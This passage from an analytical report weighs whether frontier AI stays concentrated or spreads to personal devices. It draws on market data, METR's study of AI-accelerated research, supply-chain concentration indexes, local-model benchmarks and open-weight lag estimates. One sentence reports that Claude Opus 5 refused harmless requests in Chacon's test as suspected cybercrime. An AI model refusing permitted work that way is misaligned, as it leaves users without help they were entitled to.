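So far, the evidence for the forecast is weaker than these costs suggest. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, expected the market for the most advanced models to be highly concentrated, with few companies. OpenAI's GPT-4 had a clear lead at the time. By November 2024, sixteen developers had better models than the original GPT-4, and xAI had reached the top three within seventeen months of its founding. In one ranking based on users' preferences, the leading model had only about a 55 per cent chance of beating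 the runner-up on a given request.

Competition has continued since then. The OECD counted 9 developers of language models for reasoning, coding and similar work in January 2024 and 47 in April 2026. Over about three years, the number of developers with the best model available at its price rose from two to eight, and a model usually kept that lead for only a few months. Not all eight were competing to offer the strongest model, because a developer could also qualify by offering the best cheap one.

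Strong competition can even make it harder to stay in the market. Korinek and Vipra report that observers in 2024 thought leading developers' prices barely covered the cost of running their models. A company in that position cannot recover its training costs from customers, so it has to rely on investors or a profitable parent company. Some smaller developers effectively gave up their independence. In March 2024, for example, Microsoft hired the founders and most of the staff of Inflection AI as part of a $650 million licensing deal.

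When five or six strong companies compete, customers can switch, prices fall, and no single company decides what everyone may do. This weakens the fear that one company will control AI more than it weakens the forecast, which is only that the strongest systems will remain few and expensive.

### Paying for better answers

Since OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models in September 2024, developers have also been able to improve answers by using more computation each time a model replies. A reasoning model writes out many intermediate steps before it answers, and writing more steps costs more. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many tests into a Capabilities Index. It found that the top score had risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for models without this kind of reasoning. Reasoning models are also trained differently, so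 the comparison does not isolate the effect of longer thinking.

A closer comparison is between OpenAI's ordinary models and their "Pro" versions, which spend more computation on each answer.

| Model | Ordinary version | Pro version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 150.0 | 150.3 | 0.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 153.3 | 155.1 | 1.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 156.5 | 158.6 | 2.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 158.7 | 161.7 | 3.0 |

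At 14 points a year, these differences equal about one to eleven weeks of progress at the frontier. The margins of error overlap, so the exact sizes are unreliable. On this evidence, paying more for a single answer gives a modest advantage.

The number of copies a user can run probably matters more. The OECD points out that AI agents, which carry out long tasks in many steps, can raise the amount of text a model processes by orders of magnitude. The owner of a data centre can run thousands of copies on different parts of a problem, or have them all attempt the same part and keep the best result. Someone with the same model and one computer can make only a few attempts at a time. The difference is largest when answers are easy to check, as with software that has to pass a test, and smaller when nobody can tell which answer is right.

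Publishing the weights would therefore not make everyone equal, because most people could afford to run only a few copies of the models Amodei compares to geniuses.

### When AI speeds up AI research

The companies that build frontier models also use them to build the next ones. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks between August and October 2026 studying how much this had accelerated research at Anthropic. It examined internal performance data on released and unreleased models, reviewed computing and staffing records, and interviewed about fifteen employees. METR found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to help from AI (summarised in Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

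The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how one analyses the tests, and drops to 1.4 times when models from other companies are included. It is also hard for outsiders to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team found most informative. Anthropic said the information "could accelerate other AI developers", so it evidently believes it knows things that would help its rivals.

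Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much researchers' work would have to speed up to double the pace of AI progress. Progress comes from more training computation and from better methods. If only the methods improve faster, they must improve two to three times as fast. Better methods require both researchers' work and computation for experiments. If the two matter equally, the work has to speed up by the square of that figure, or four to nine times. Because easy ideas would also run out sooner, Cotra arrives at roughly ten times, with wide uncertainty. Anthropic's staff informally estimated that internal models had sped up their own work about twelve times.

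Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes how much of this is due to AI. Faster researchers have more ideas to test, so Anthropic had good reason to give them more computation too. Allowing for that brings AI's share of the acceleration below half. Tadepalli's argument uses a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

rate of progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research computation^0.45

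The formula matters more to the question of concentration than the exact share does. A rival with equally good AI researchers but only a tenth of the leader's computation for experiments would progress at 0.1^0.45, or about 35 per cent, of the leader's rate. Whether progress comes mainly from better AI or from more computation, a company with both has an advantage over one with only the model.

Unreleased models add to this advantage. A developer can use a new model in its own research while outsiders still have the previous one, so comparisons of released models understate the developer's lead. Even so, one company may not pull away from the others, because competing laboratories have AI researchers of their own. If all of them accelerate equally, their order stays the same, and the gap would widen mainly between them and everyone without comparable computing power. Cotra notes that if the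 acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, within a year. METR's figures are weak evidence that it will compound, because they come from one company over a short period.

### Many developers, few suppliers

Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measured concentration at each stage of the AI supply chain using the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index. The index is the sum of the squares of each firm's market share, multiplied by 10,000. A market split equally among four firms scores 2,500, and a monopoly scores 10,000. American competition authorities treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same index.

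| Stage | Index, as of July 2026 | Equivalent number of equal firms |
|---|---|---|
| Developers of frontier models (2025) | About 490 | 20 |
| Use of frontier models | About 1,150 | 9 |
| Cloud computing | 1,410 | 7 |
| Chip design software | 2,030 | 5 |
| High-bandwidth memory | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced chip packaging | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Machines that print the most advanced chips | About 10,000 | 1 |

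The first two rows count against the forecast, but both are poor measures of concentration among the most capable systems. The figure for developers comes from a list of 164 "frontier" models released in 2025, far more than could be among the most capable at any one time. The figure for use comes from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. It attracts customers who like to switch between models, and its data exclude people who use a developer's own website or app. Chinese open-weight models accounted for about 66 per cent of OpenRouter's activity in July 2026, which shows that many of its customers did not need the strongest closed model, but not that the Chinese models had caught up with it.

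AI development is much more concentrated by country than by developer. Akimitsu found that, with developers grouped by nationality, the concentration index rose from about 2,977 in 2023 to about 5,539 in the first seven months of 2026, because nearly all the models came from the United States and China.

The supply of AI chips is clearly concentrated. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC does about 90 per cent of the packaging that joins processors and memory into an AI chip, and the Dutch company ASML makes all the machines that print the most advanced circuits. Rival AI developers therefore depend on the same few companies. The OECD lists preferential access to chips for large or integrated buyers as a risk to competition. But phones and laptops also need advanced chips, so a bottleneck in producing them would hold back AI on personal devices as well as in data centres.

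### Training on many small machines

Slow communication is the main obstacle to training a model on thousands of people's pooled computers instead of in a company's giant data centre. In ordinary training, the correction to an early part of a model depends on calculations in all the later parts, so the chips have to exchange data constantly. Fast cables make this practical inside one building, but home internet connections are far slower.

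One solution is to give each participant a full copy of the model, let the copies train separately for a while and then average the results. INTELLECT-1, a model with ten billion weights released in November 2024, used this kind of method. It scored 100 on Epoch AI's index, about level with LLaMA-13B, a small model Meta had released 21 months earlier. OpenAI's o1-mini, released two months before INTELLECT-1, had scored 137. Distributed training had produced a working model, but it was far behind the frontier. Each participant also needed enough memory to hold the whole model, which most home computers lack.

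The company Spheroid Labs is trying to remove that requirement. Toth and Oprisa (2026), in *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain*, split a small twelve-layer text model into three blocks that could train separately. On a single chip, this method did nearly as well as ordinary training, with an error of 1.36 against 1.32. A run on three host computers over the public internet reduced the error from 5.58 to 1.81. In simulations of a similar model, the error was 2.10 when every machine's update arrived on time and 2.60 when only 42 per cent did, and the model learned nothing when none arrived. These experiments support the method at a very small scale, and the machines used data-centre chips, not the kind in people's homes.

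The same company also ran a model of about 76 billion weights across three hosts, but this tested only inference, which is much easier to divide among machines than training. Larger distributed training runs could help universities, small firms and volunteers make useful models without renting a large cluster. To build models as strong as the leaders', they would also have to match the leaders' total computation. Any method that lets scattered machines train together would also let the largest companies combine their data centres.

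## The case that AI will move onto personal machines

Most people who expect AI to move onto personal machines agree that frontier models will remain expensive to train. But they point out that the memory and power needed to run a model of a given ability have been falling quickly. If that continues, people could use a laptop or phone for much of what they now send to a data centre.

Michael Ahn, who teaches public policy at the University of Massachusetts Boston, uses the term personal AI for AI that runs on users' own devices. In *How AI's future will echo the rise of the PC* (Ahn, 2026), a Brookings Institution article, he expects large developers to keep training the core models centrally, while each user's device adapts a model to its owner and runs it. The device might fine-tune the model, which means training it a little more on the owner's material, or add an adapter, a small set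 of extra weights for one kind of task. It can also leave the weights unchanged and search the owner's files for relevant passages to give the model along with the question. The personal data stays on the device, and the model keeps working without a connection.

Ahn points out that phones and laptops increasingly contain neural processing units, chips designed to run AI models, and that small models are improving. He forecasts that more people will run models themselves and make many decisions about how they behave, but that building the most advanced models will remain concentrated. This is a narrower claim than Priscilla Li's prediction that renting AI will end. However, Ahn gives no measurements or dates and relies heavily on the personal computer as a precedent.

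Andrej Karpathy, who had worked at OpenAI and led AI at Tesla, also compared AI to early computing in *Software is Changing (Again)*, a talk to students in June 2025. But he likened it to computing in the 1960s, because large models were still so expensive to run that people had to time-share central machines. He said the personal computing revolution had not happened yet because it did not make economic sense. He saw an early sign of it in the Mac mini, a small Apple desktop that suits some models. By early 2026 he had bought one to experiment with personal agents, and Willison (2026) quotes his report that the shop was selling them "like hotcakes". Those sales are weak evidence of a shift, since an agent on a Mac mini can still use a model in a data centre.

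Karpathy also noticed that early computers went first to governments, for work such as ballistics, and reached consumers much later, while language models went to consumers first. He used one to ask how to boil an egg. This difference from the 1960s weakens the parallel a little. A hobbyist in 1975 bought an Altair partly because there was hardly any other way to have your own computer, whereas anyone with a phone can already use AI.

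### Frey's argument for decentralised experiment

Carl Benedikt Frey, an economic historian at Oxford, argues that many independent efforts will achieve more than a few large ones. In *How the Battle for Control Could Crush AI's Promise* (Frey, 2025), an article for the International Monetary Fund's magazine, he claims that central direction works well for catching up with a known technology but badly when nobody knows what will work. The Soviet Union grew fast for decades, but government officials directed research in Zelenograd, the town near Moscow that was its answer to Silicon Valley. In California, engineers moved between start-ups that were trying different things at the same time.

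Frey's second case is Japan. By 1980 its car workers were 17 per cent more productive than American ones, and its firms excelled at refining products that others had invented. Those firms fell behind when software became more important than hardware in computing. Frey credits America's success partly to its competition authorities, which made IBM sell software separately from hardware and broke up the telephone monopoly AT&T, leaving room for newcomers.

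He expects AI to follow the same pattern. He writes that language models grew 10,000-fold between 2019 and 2024 yet scored only about 5 per cent on ARC, a test of reasoning, while a much leaner method that searches for a program to solve each puzzle passed 20 per cent. In the World Economic Forum's *An Oxford professor on AI’s potential for humanity* (2026), he went further, saying the "era of scaling" was ending.

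The evidence on scaling is against him so far. His ARC figures are old and do not reflect what reasoning models can do. Frontier scores have risen faster since those models arrived, and Mertens and colleagues attributed most of the frontier's performance to computation. His historical argument is more persuasive, but it concerns how many organisations are free to try things, and a hundred start-ups could do that while renting processors from the same data centre. Personal machines matter here because people who have a model's weights can try things its developer did not. In 2026, for example, a programmer known as antirez got a model with 284 billion weights to run on a laptop.

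### How a small model catches up with an older large one

Developers can improve a small model by training it for longer. For any fixed amount of training computation, there is a best balance between the size of a model and the amount of text it learns from. Developers now use far more text than that balance requires. Epoch AI's list of findings, *Open-weight models*, reports that recent models use about 20 times more data per weight than the best ratio found in 2022. This wastes computation during training, but everyone who runs the model afterwards benefits from its smaller size. Developers have also improved the quality of the data and the later stages of training, in which a model practises reasoning through problems step by step.

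A small model can also learn from a larger model's answers, a method known as distillation. In the data behind Epoch AI's estimates, for example, Qwen2.5 32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba with about 33 billion weights, scored 47 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. Four months later DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, released a version trained on the output of its own R1, a model about twenty times larger. That version scored 62 per cent at the same size. Because distillation requires a large model, progress on personal machines depends partly on somebody continuing to pay for large ones.

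Developers and users can also store each weight less precisely. The memory a model needs is roughly:

gigabytes = billions of weights × bits per weight / 8

A model with 27 billion weights takes up 54 gigabytes at the usual 16 bits per weight, which requires a workstation, but only 13.5 gigabytes at 4 bits, which fits on a good gaming computer. The loss of quality is fairly small. Saad-Falcon and colleagues tested eight models at 16, 8 and 4 bits, and found that each halving lowered accuracy by about 2.5 percentage points. Going from 16 bits to 4 also cut energy use by a factor of three or more. On one graduate-level test, a model with 14 billion weights at 4 bits scored 49.0 per cent, while one with 4 billion at 16 bits scored 48.5, even though the weights of the larger model take up less memory (7 gigabytes against 8).

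Speed is a separate problem. A model produces text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and for every token the machine has to read the weights it uses from memory. For a single user, this reading usually takes longer than the arithmetic, which is why Karpathy thought the Mac mini suitable. The upper limit is:

tokens per second = memory speed / gigabytes read per token

Apple's M4 Max chip can read 546 gigabytes a second from memory. To run a model with 70 billion weights stored at 4 bits, it has to read about 40 gigabytes for each token, so it cannot produce more than 14 tokens a second. In practice it produces 8 to 12, according to *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026), an article on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Developers have largely got around this limit with a design called a mixture of experts, which uses only some of the weights for each token,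 though all of them still have to fit in memory. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120B has 117 billion weights but uses only 5.1 billion for each token, and it produces 40 to 60 tokens a second on the same chip.

The laptop version of DeepSeek V4 Flash combines the last two methods. The model uses 13 billion of its 284 billion weights for each token, and antirez reduced it to 81 gigabytes by storing most of the weights at about 2 bits each and the most sensitive parts at 8.

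Better chips have contributed less than one might expect, at least on laptops. The maximum memory in a MacBook Pro stayed at 128 gigabytes from 2024 to 2026, while memory speed rose by about half. Hardware has mattered more over a longer period, because machines with that much memory available for AI have become common only since about 2020. Saad-Falcon and colleagues warn that rising memory prices could slow the spread of larger local models.

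### A million questions for local models

*Intelligence per Watt*, by Saad-Falcon and colleagues, has the largest set of measurements of what local models can do. The team tested more than twenty models that use at most 20 billion weights per token, on hardware from Apple's M4 Max to data-centre processors. They also included GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro for comparison. Of the little over a million questions in the study, half were real requests to ChatGPT, and nearly all the others were reasoning problems in subjects such as mathematics and physics. About 38,500 came from two established tests of academic knowledge.

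On questions with a known answer, the local model succeeded if it answered correctly. On the ChatGPT requests, another AI model compared the local model's reply with one from Qwen3-235B, a large model and the best open-weight one of August 2025, and the local model succeeded if it won or tied. The study calls this a comparison with frontier models, but tying with Qwen3-235B is easier than tying with GPT-5 would have been.

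To measure progress, the team paired the best local model of each year with a leading local machine.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Mixtral 8x7B | Llama 3.1 8B | gpt-oss-120B |
| Chip | Nvidia Quadro RTX 6000 | Nvidia RTX 6000 Ada | Apple M4 Max |
| Success rate | 23.2% | 48.7% | 71.3% |
| Success per watt (2023 = 1) | 1 | 2.3 | 5.3 |

The last row shows the measure that gives the paper its title, the success rate divided by the power the chip draws. The figures imply that average power fell from about 293 watts in 2023 to 171 in 2025, a factor of 1.7. The success rate rose 3.1-fold over the same period, and multiplying the two gives the 5.3-fold gain.

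Some of the improvement comes from allowing a personal machine more memory. The 2023 card has 24 gigabytes and the 2025 computer has 128. The 2025 model takes up 63 gigabytes, so it would not have fitted on the 2023 card. The paper also reports that local models can handle 88.7 per cent of the questions, but that figure counts a question as answered if any of the local models succeeded. To match it, a user would need to have all of them and know in advance which one to use for each question.

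The results also depend on the kind of question. The best local model succeeded on 88.9 per cent of the ChatGPT requests but only 64.9 per cent of the reasoning problems. In a smaller breakdown by difficulty, the models of August 2025 could not reliably solve 16.5 per cent of the reasoning problems. Success on those problems rose from 3.3 to 4.7 per cent in two years. A low score was inevitable because the team defined the group by the models' failures, but the result does show that models had barely improved on a substantial share of hard problems.

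Every question in the main study was a single request with a single reply, in text and no longer than 32,000 characters. The study therefore left out long conversations, images and, most importantly, the work of agents, where small differences in reliability matter much more. If a task requires a hundred correct steps and the agent cannot correct its mistakes, an agent that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time finishes 37 per cent of its tasks, while one that is right 99.9 per cent of the time finishes 90 per cent.

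The team ran a small check with 245 agent tasks. The open-weight model MiniMax-M2.5 completed 37.5 per cent of the command-line tasks on an M4 Max and 39.7 per cent on a server with eight data-centre processors, but took about eleven times as long on the M4 Max. On general assistant tasks, it completed 14.2 and 16.4 per cent respectively. Moving the model to a personal machine therefore made it much slower but only slightly less accurate. The check did not include any closed frontier model, so it does not measure how far local agents are behind the best ones.

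### How far behind a personal machine is

In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that models able to fit on a single gaming card match the test scores of frontier models 6 to 12 months later. The card was Nvidia's RTX 5090, which cost less than $2,500. Epoch AI warned that the real lag might be somewhat longer, because developers of small open-weight models are more likely to tune them to particular tests.

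Its own data show how large the difference can be. Microsoft's Phi-4, a small model from December 2024, scored 57.5 per cent on GPQA Diamond, above the 54 per cent Claude 3.5 Sonnet had scored six months earlier. But in a ranking based on which answers users prefer, it was behind the June 2023 version of GPT-4, which was eighteen months older. The lag was shorter for another small model, Alibaba's Qwen3 30B from July 2025, which was about nine months behind in the same ranking, within Epoch AI's range. Larger models also do worse outside public tests. The analysis *how far behind are open models*, posted on LessWrong, found that open-weight models in general were 4 to 6 months behind on public tests and 8 to 10 months behind on private ones, which developers cannot train for.

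The gaming-card estimate is now more than a year old. Epoch AI has since updated its figure for the largest open-weight models, which were about four months behind in early 2026, but has not published a new one for consumer hardware. The best substitute is the Hugging Face article of May 2026, which identified the strongest model that would run at a usable speed on the most expensive MacBook Pro. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several difficult tests, the strongest such model scored 10 in May 2024, 33 in October 2025 and 47 in May 2026.

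Qwen3.6 27B, which at 15 gigabytes fits on a gaming card, scored 46 on the index. Claude Fable 5, the best closed model at the time, scored 60 on a slightly newer version in June 2026 (yaroslavvb, 2026, *How far behind is open-source AI?*). The actual gap is probably a little wider than 14 points, because the index tests full-precision models on servers and a 4-bit copy typically scores one to three points lower.

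The article also says that laptop AI doubles every 10.7 months, more than twice as fast as Moore's law, the old rule that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every two years. This comparison means little because a score of 40 on a set of tests does not indicate twice as much intelligence as a score of 20, and a different set of tests would have given a different rate.

Another test, MMLU-Pro, gives a rough estimate of the lag in months. *The LLM Time Machine*, by jhammant, reports measurements made on a MacBook, where Qwen3.6 27B scored 86 in April 2026. In Epoch AI's data, the first frontier model to reach 86 was Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, thirteen months earlier. Scores near the top of this test are so close together that a one-point difference would change the estimate by several months, but a lag of about a year is consistent with the older estimate.

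Local models do better in practical tests. *Local Model Performance on an M5 Max*, by GitButler co-founder Scott Chacon, tested models on 22 small programming and lookup tasks, six times each, with the local models running on a $5,000 laptop. The best local model, Meta's Muse Glimmer, passed 93 per cent of its runs, compared with 94 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and 95 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, both used over the internet. Muse Glimmer took an average of 85 seconds on the bug-fixing tasks, while Opus 5 took 13. The tasks were easy enough that most models did well, so the results don't show how much the models would differ on difficult work.

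Phones are further behind. Saad-Falcon and colleagues ran a 4-bit model with 4 billion weights on an iPhone 16 Pro, where it answered 38 per cent of questions correctly and took 37 seconds per question. On a desktop with an M4 Max chip, the same model answered 44.5 per cent correctly and took 3.5 seconds per question. The phone drew less than 10 watts and the desktop 240, so the phone did more per watt, but few people would wait over half a minute for an answer that is probably wrong.

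Ahmad Osman (2026), in *The Desktop Frontier*, predicts that by late 2027 a single RTX 5090 will run a model as capable as GLM-5.2, one of the strongest open-weight models of mid-2026. GLM-5.2 has 744 billion weights and needs a server or a very expensive workstation. Osman relies on the "densing law", a finding from 51 open models that the number of weights needed for a given performance halves about every three and a half months:

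weights needed after t months = weights needed now × (1/2)^(t / 3.5)

At that rate, 744 billion weights would shrink to about 21 billion after 18 months, which would fit easily on the card. But the finding comes from five older tests of knowledge, mathematics and short programs, and nobody has shown that it holds for agents. Qwen3.6 27B already beats one of the same company's larger models, which has 397 billion weights, on some coding tests, but the larger model still wins several comparisons of knowledge and reasoning. Osman runs a company that sells local AI systems, and even he expects a gap to remain between local models and the frontier. A local model that matched GLM-5.2 in late 2027 would be about a year and a half behind it.

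### Whether good enough is enough

A permanent lag may not matter if people stop needing the best model. Supporters of local AI argue that, for many tasks, even people who could rent a stronger model would notice no difference. Tomasz Tunguz, a venture investor, sorted his own tasks and found that about half were simple, mostly e-mail, scheduling, summaries and administration. He compared a local model with Claude Opus 4.5 on eight of them. Opus was better at structure and polish, but he concluded that its lead rarely mattered for routine work. Saad-Falcon and colleagues cite a finding that 77 per cent of ChatGPT requests are for practical guidance, information or help with writing, the kinds of request that local models handle best.

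But the standard for good enough has been rising. Osman recalls that Mistral 7B, a small model from 2023, was better than anyone expected at its release, and says it is useless for the agents he runs now. Someone who was satisfied with a model that drafted e-mails in 2024 may want one that manages the whole inbox in 2027. The share of tasks is also a poor guide to the share of value, because a company may pay more for one difficult engineering task than for a thousand summaries. In a lawsuit or a financial market, a model is good enough only if the other side does not have a better one.

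The reply is therefore strongest for tasks that can be done perfectly, such as transcribing a meeting or finding a figure in a contract, because a better model cannot improve on a perfect answer. In Chacon's test, every local model correctly answered every question about a 5,000-word manual.

Even for those tasks, a data centre can run the same small model, so owning the machine has to offer some other advantage. Tunguz thinks the only one that matters is a faster response. Chacon's results support him for short questions, which the quickest local model answered in 0.6 seconds, compared with 2.7 for Opus 5, but not for longer work, where the cloud models were much faster. Chacon also found that none of the models on his laptop refused a request. Opus 5 made no mistakes in the answers it gave, and its only failures were eight runs in which the service refused harmless requests as suspected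 cybercrime.

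## The case that a concentrated frontier and wide spread go together

The strongest AI could stay in a few data centres while slightly older abilities spread to almost everyone, and falling costs could cause both. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, argue that as costs fall, more people, including small developers, can afford existing abilities, while the largest spenders can build something better and so keep their lead.

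### The access effect and the performance effect

The argument starts with compute efficiency, which is how much performance a developer gets for the money it spends on training computation. This depends on how much computation a dollar buys and how well the training method uses it:

computation = h(dollars)

performance = a(computation) = a(h(dollars))

In 2017, training a program to correctly classify 93 per cent of the pictures in ImageNet, a standard collection, cost over $1,000. By 2021 it cost $5. Pilz and colleagues report that the computation a dollar buys doubled about every two years, while the computation needed halved every nine months because of better algorithms. Over four years, those rates give a fourfold gain from hardware and a fortyfold gain from algorithms. Together they would bring $1,000 down to about $6, so most of the saving came from better algorithms.

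Any such improvement lowers the cost of a given level of performance, so more people can afford it (the access effect). It also increases the performance that a given amount of money buys, which helps everyone who is already spending, including the leader (the performance effect).

As an example with invented figures, suppose the cost of training a model to a fixed level falls by two-thirds every year, and training one with a certain ability costs $100 million today.

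| Years from now | Cost of today's $100 million ability | What $100 million will buy, at today's prices |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 million | $100 million |
| 2.1 | $10 million | $1 billion |
| 4.2 | $1 million | $10 billion |
| 6.3 | $100,000 | $100 billion |
| 8.4 | $10,000 | $1 trillion |

The middle column shows the access effect and the last column the performance effect. After 8.4 years, a hobbyist with $10,000 could train a model that only a large company can afford today. But a company still spending $100 million could by then train a model that would cost $1 trillion today. As long as both keep spending the same amounts, the hobbyist stays equally far behind:

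lag in years = ln(leader's spending / follower's spending) / ln(annual fall in cost)

With these figures, the lag is ln(10,000) / ln(3), or 8.4 years. A firm spending a tenth as much as the leader would be 2.1 years behind.

The largest spenders also tend to discover new abilities, because they have the best-performing models at any given time. Some abilities appear only above a threshold. For example, a language model with too little training can hardly write a coherent sentence, so it is useless as a chatbot. The first developer to cross such a threshold may have no competition until costs fall further. Some specialised models are exceptions. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a thousandth as much computation to train as GPT-3, a language model OpenAI developed in the same year.

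The table assumes that everyone's spending stays constant and that everyone benefits from each improvement. Both assumptions understate the leaders' advantage. GPT-3 cost about $4.6 million to train in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million in 2023. Leading developers have also become more secretive. OpenAI published the design and training methods of GPT-2 in 2019 but almost none of this information for GPT-4.

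### When followers catch up

Followers catch up when better performance stops being useful. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99 per cent accuracy since the early 2000s, so a developer with a thousand times the budget has almost nothing left to gain. The access effect continues after the leader reaches such a ceiling, so others eventually reach it too. The ceiling can also be practical. If a voice-controlled device responds to only twenty commands, recognising rare words more accurately doesn't make it more useful.

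Diminishing returns can have a similar effect without a ceiling. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) argue in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* that returns to computation shrink so quickly that even a company that increases its computation exponentially faster than others will eventually have little advantage in ability. The equation that Mertens and colleagues fitted to test scores illustrates how this could happen. If the leader always uses ten times as much training computation as the follower, the leader scores 69 per cent when the follower scores 50. After both increase their computation a hundredfold, the 19-point gap shrinks to about 8.5 points, and after another hundredfold increase it shrinks to about 2.

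Part of that convergence comes from the test's upper limit, and a harder test would show a larger gap. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) extends the argument to the computation that models use when they answer. Adding computation to a single task eventually helps less and less. But the leading company can also use extra computation to do more tasks, with the same amount for each, and the thousandth software bug it fixes may be worth as much as the first.

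A leader can also keep its customers after losing its technical lead. Pilz and colleagues give the example of Google, which built its chatbot into its search engine and office software, making it inconvenient to switch to an equally good rival.

### Releasing the weights

The illustration so far assumes that each developer has only the models it trains itself. If a company publishes a model's weights, other people can use the model without waiting for training costs to fall. The hobbyist's wait drops from 8.4 years to nothing on the day of release, although running the model still requires suitable hardware. Pilz and colleagues call this kind of spread immediate and irreversible.

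How quickly abilities spread therefore depends on companies' decisions as well as on costs, and those decisions can change. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg published an essay in July 2024 calling open-source AI the way forward, but that by April 2026 Meta was reportedly preparing a closed model, with open versions to follow eventually. The Chinese company Baidu did the opposite and released its ERNIE 4.5 model openly, citing DeepSeek's example. Governments can also intervene. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), the US government debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

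### How far behind open-weight models are

The capability lag is the time between a frontier model reaching a level of ability and an open-weight model matching it. Epoch AI estimated this lag for every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. For each day, it took the open-weight model with the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index and found the latest date when the best model overall was not significantly better. The lag averaged four months, and the gap in scores averaged 8 points, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 7 to 11.

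The rule for catching up was generous, because an open model had to beat the older closed one in only 5 per cent of simulations that allowed for uncertainty in the scores. When Epoch AI required a strictly higher score, the lag rose to six months. Six months also fits the gap in points better than four, because the frontier has recently gained 14 points a year, which is 7 points in six months but less than 5 in four.

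More recent measurements give similar results. In September 2026, Mozilla put the best open model three points behind the best closed one on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, at 60 per cent of the price. It also estimated a lag of 4.4 months from METR's data on the length of tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they take a person. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used a separate index designed for comparisons over time. On 3 December the leading open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The leading American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

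| Source | Date | Lag in time | Gap in points | Index used for the points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months | 7 | Epoch Capabilities Index |
| Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | 4 months | 8 | Epoch Capabilities Index |
| yaroslavvb, for GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | 3.4 months | 9 | Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index |
| Mozilla | September 2026 | 4.4 months | 5 | Epoch Capabilities Index |
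| Raschka, for Kimi K3.1 Pro | December 2026 | 93 days | 31 | Artificial Analysis Progress Index |
| Raschka, for Ergo | December 2026 | 177 days | 45 | Artificial Analysis Progress Index |

Points on different indexes are not comparable, and even on the same index, the lag in time and the gap in points can give different impressions of how far open models trail closed ones. The lag shows how long ago a closed model reached the open model's level, while the gap shows how much better the best closed model is now. The two can diverge because the frontier advances in jumps. In June 2026, the open model GLM-5.2 scored 51, which GPT-5.4 had reached only 3.4 months earlier, but Claude Fable 5 had since raised the frontier to 60. Someone who had been happy with GPT-5.4 could regard GLM-5.2 as nearly up to date, but someone using it to compete against a Fable 5 user was well behind.

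A lag measured in days also grows as time passes, even if nothing else changes. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. Its score was the same 29 days later, but it was then 93 days behind.

All these figures probably make open models look closer to the frontier than they are. Developers can train models to do well on public tests, and in the LessWrong analysis the lag was about twice as long on private tests. The comparisons also leave out unreleased models. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) notes that GPT-4 was released 218 days after OpenAI finished training it.

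A single figure also hides large differences between skills, as Lambert (2026) points out in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*. Mozilla's examples come mostly from tests that vendors ran themselves. On a test of work in a computer terminal, the open-weight Kimi K3 scored 88.3 and OpenAI's Sol 88.8. On professional knowledge work, however, Fable 5 led K3 by 92 Elo points, which means graders would prefer its work about 63 per cent of the time. When models had to find several facts in a text of a million tokens, the closed Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89 per cent and the open DeepSeek V4-Pro 41 per cent. Epoch AI found lags of about seven months in judging furniture assembly from photographs and six to seven months in cybersecurity.

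It is unclear whether the lag between open and closed models is shrinking. Cloutier and colleagues divide the recent history of language models into three eras and measure how long open models took to match the first leading closed model of each. This time roughly halved with each era. Open models took 8.5 months to match OpenAI's first reasoning model, and 4.8 to 6 months to match the first models that worked well as agents. But there are only three eras, and the analysts chose where each began. Better closed models are also usually available by the time an open model matches the first one of an era. Epoch AI's daily average, which compares open models with the whole history of the frontier, rose from three months to four. Overall, the evidence is more consistent with a lag that has stayed within the same range than with one that is about to disappear.

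### Why the lag is so short

Followers would be much further behind than they are if they benefited only from the fall in the computation needed to train a model. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computation in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Both are Chinese companies that publish open-weight models. Figures from Mertens and colleagues imply that the training computation needed for a fixed, modest score fell about fivefold a year. At that rate, a developer with a tenth of the leader's computation would be about 17 months behind.

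Even the lag of 8 to 10 months on private tests is well short of that. It corresponds to having a third or a quarter as much computation, so something seems to make the followers' computation about three times as effective. The calculation is rough because Epoch AI's spending figures include experiments and serving customers as well as training.

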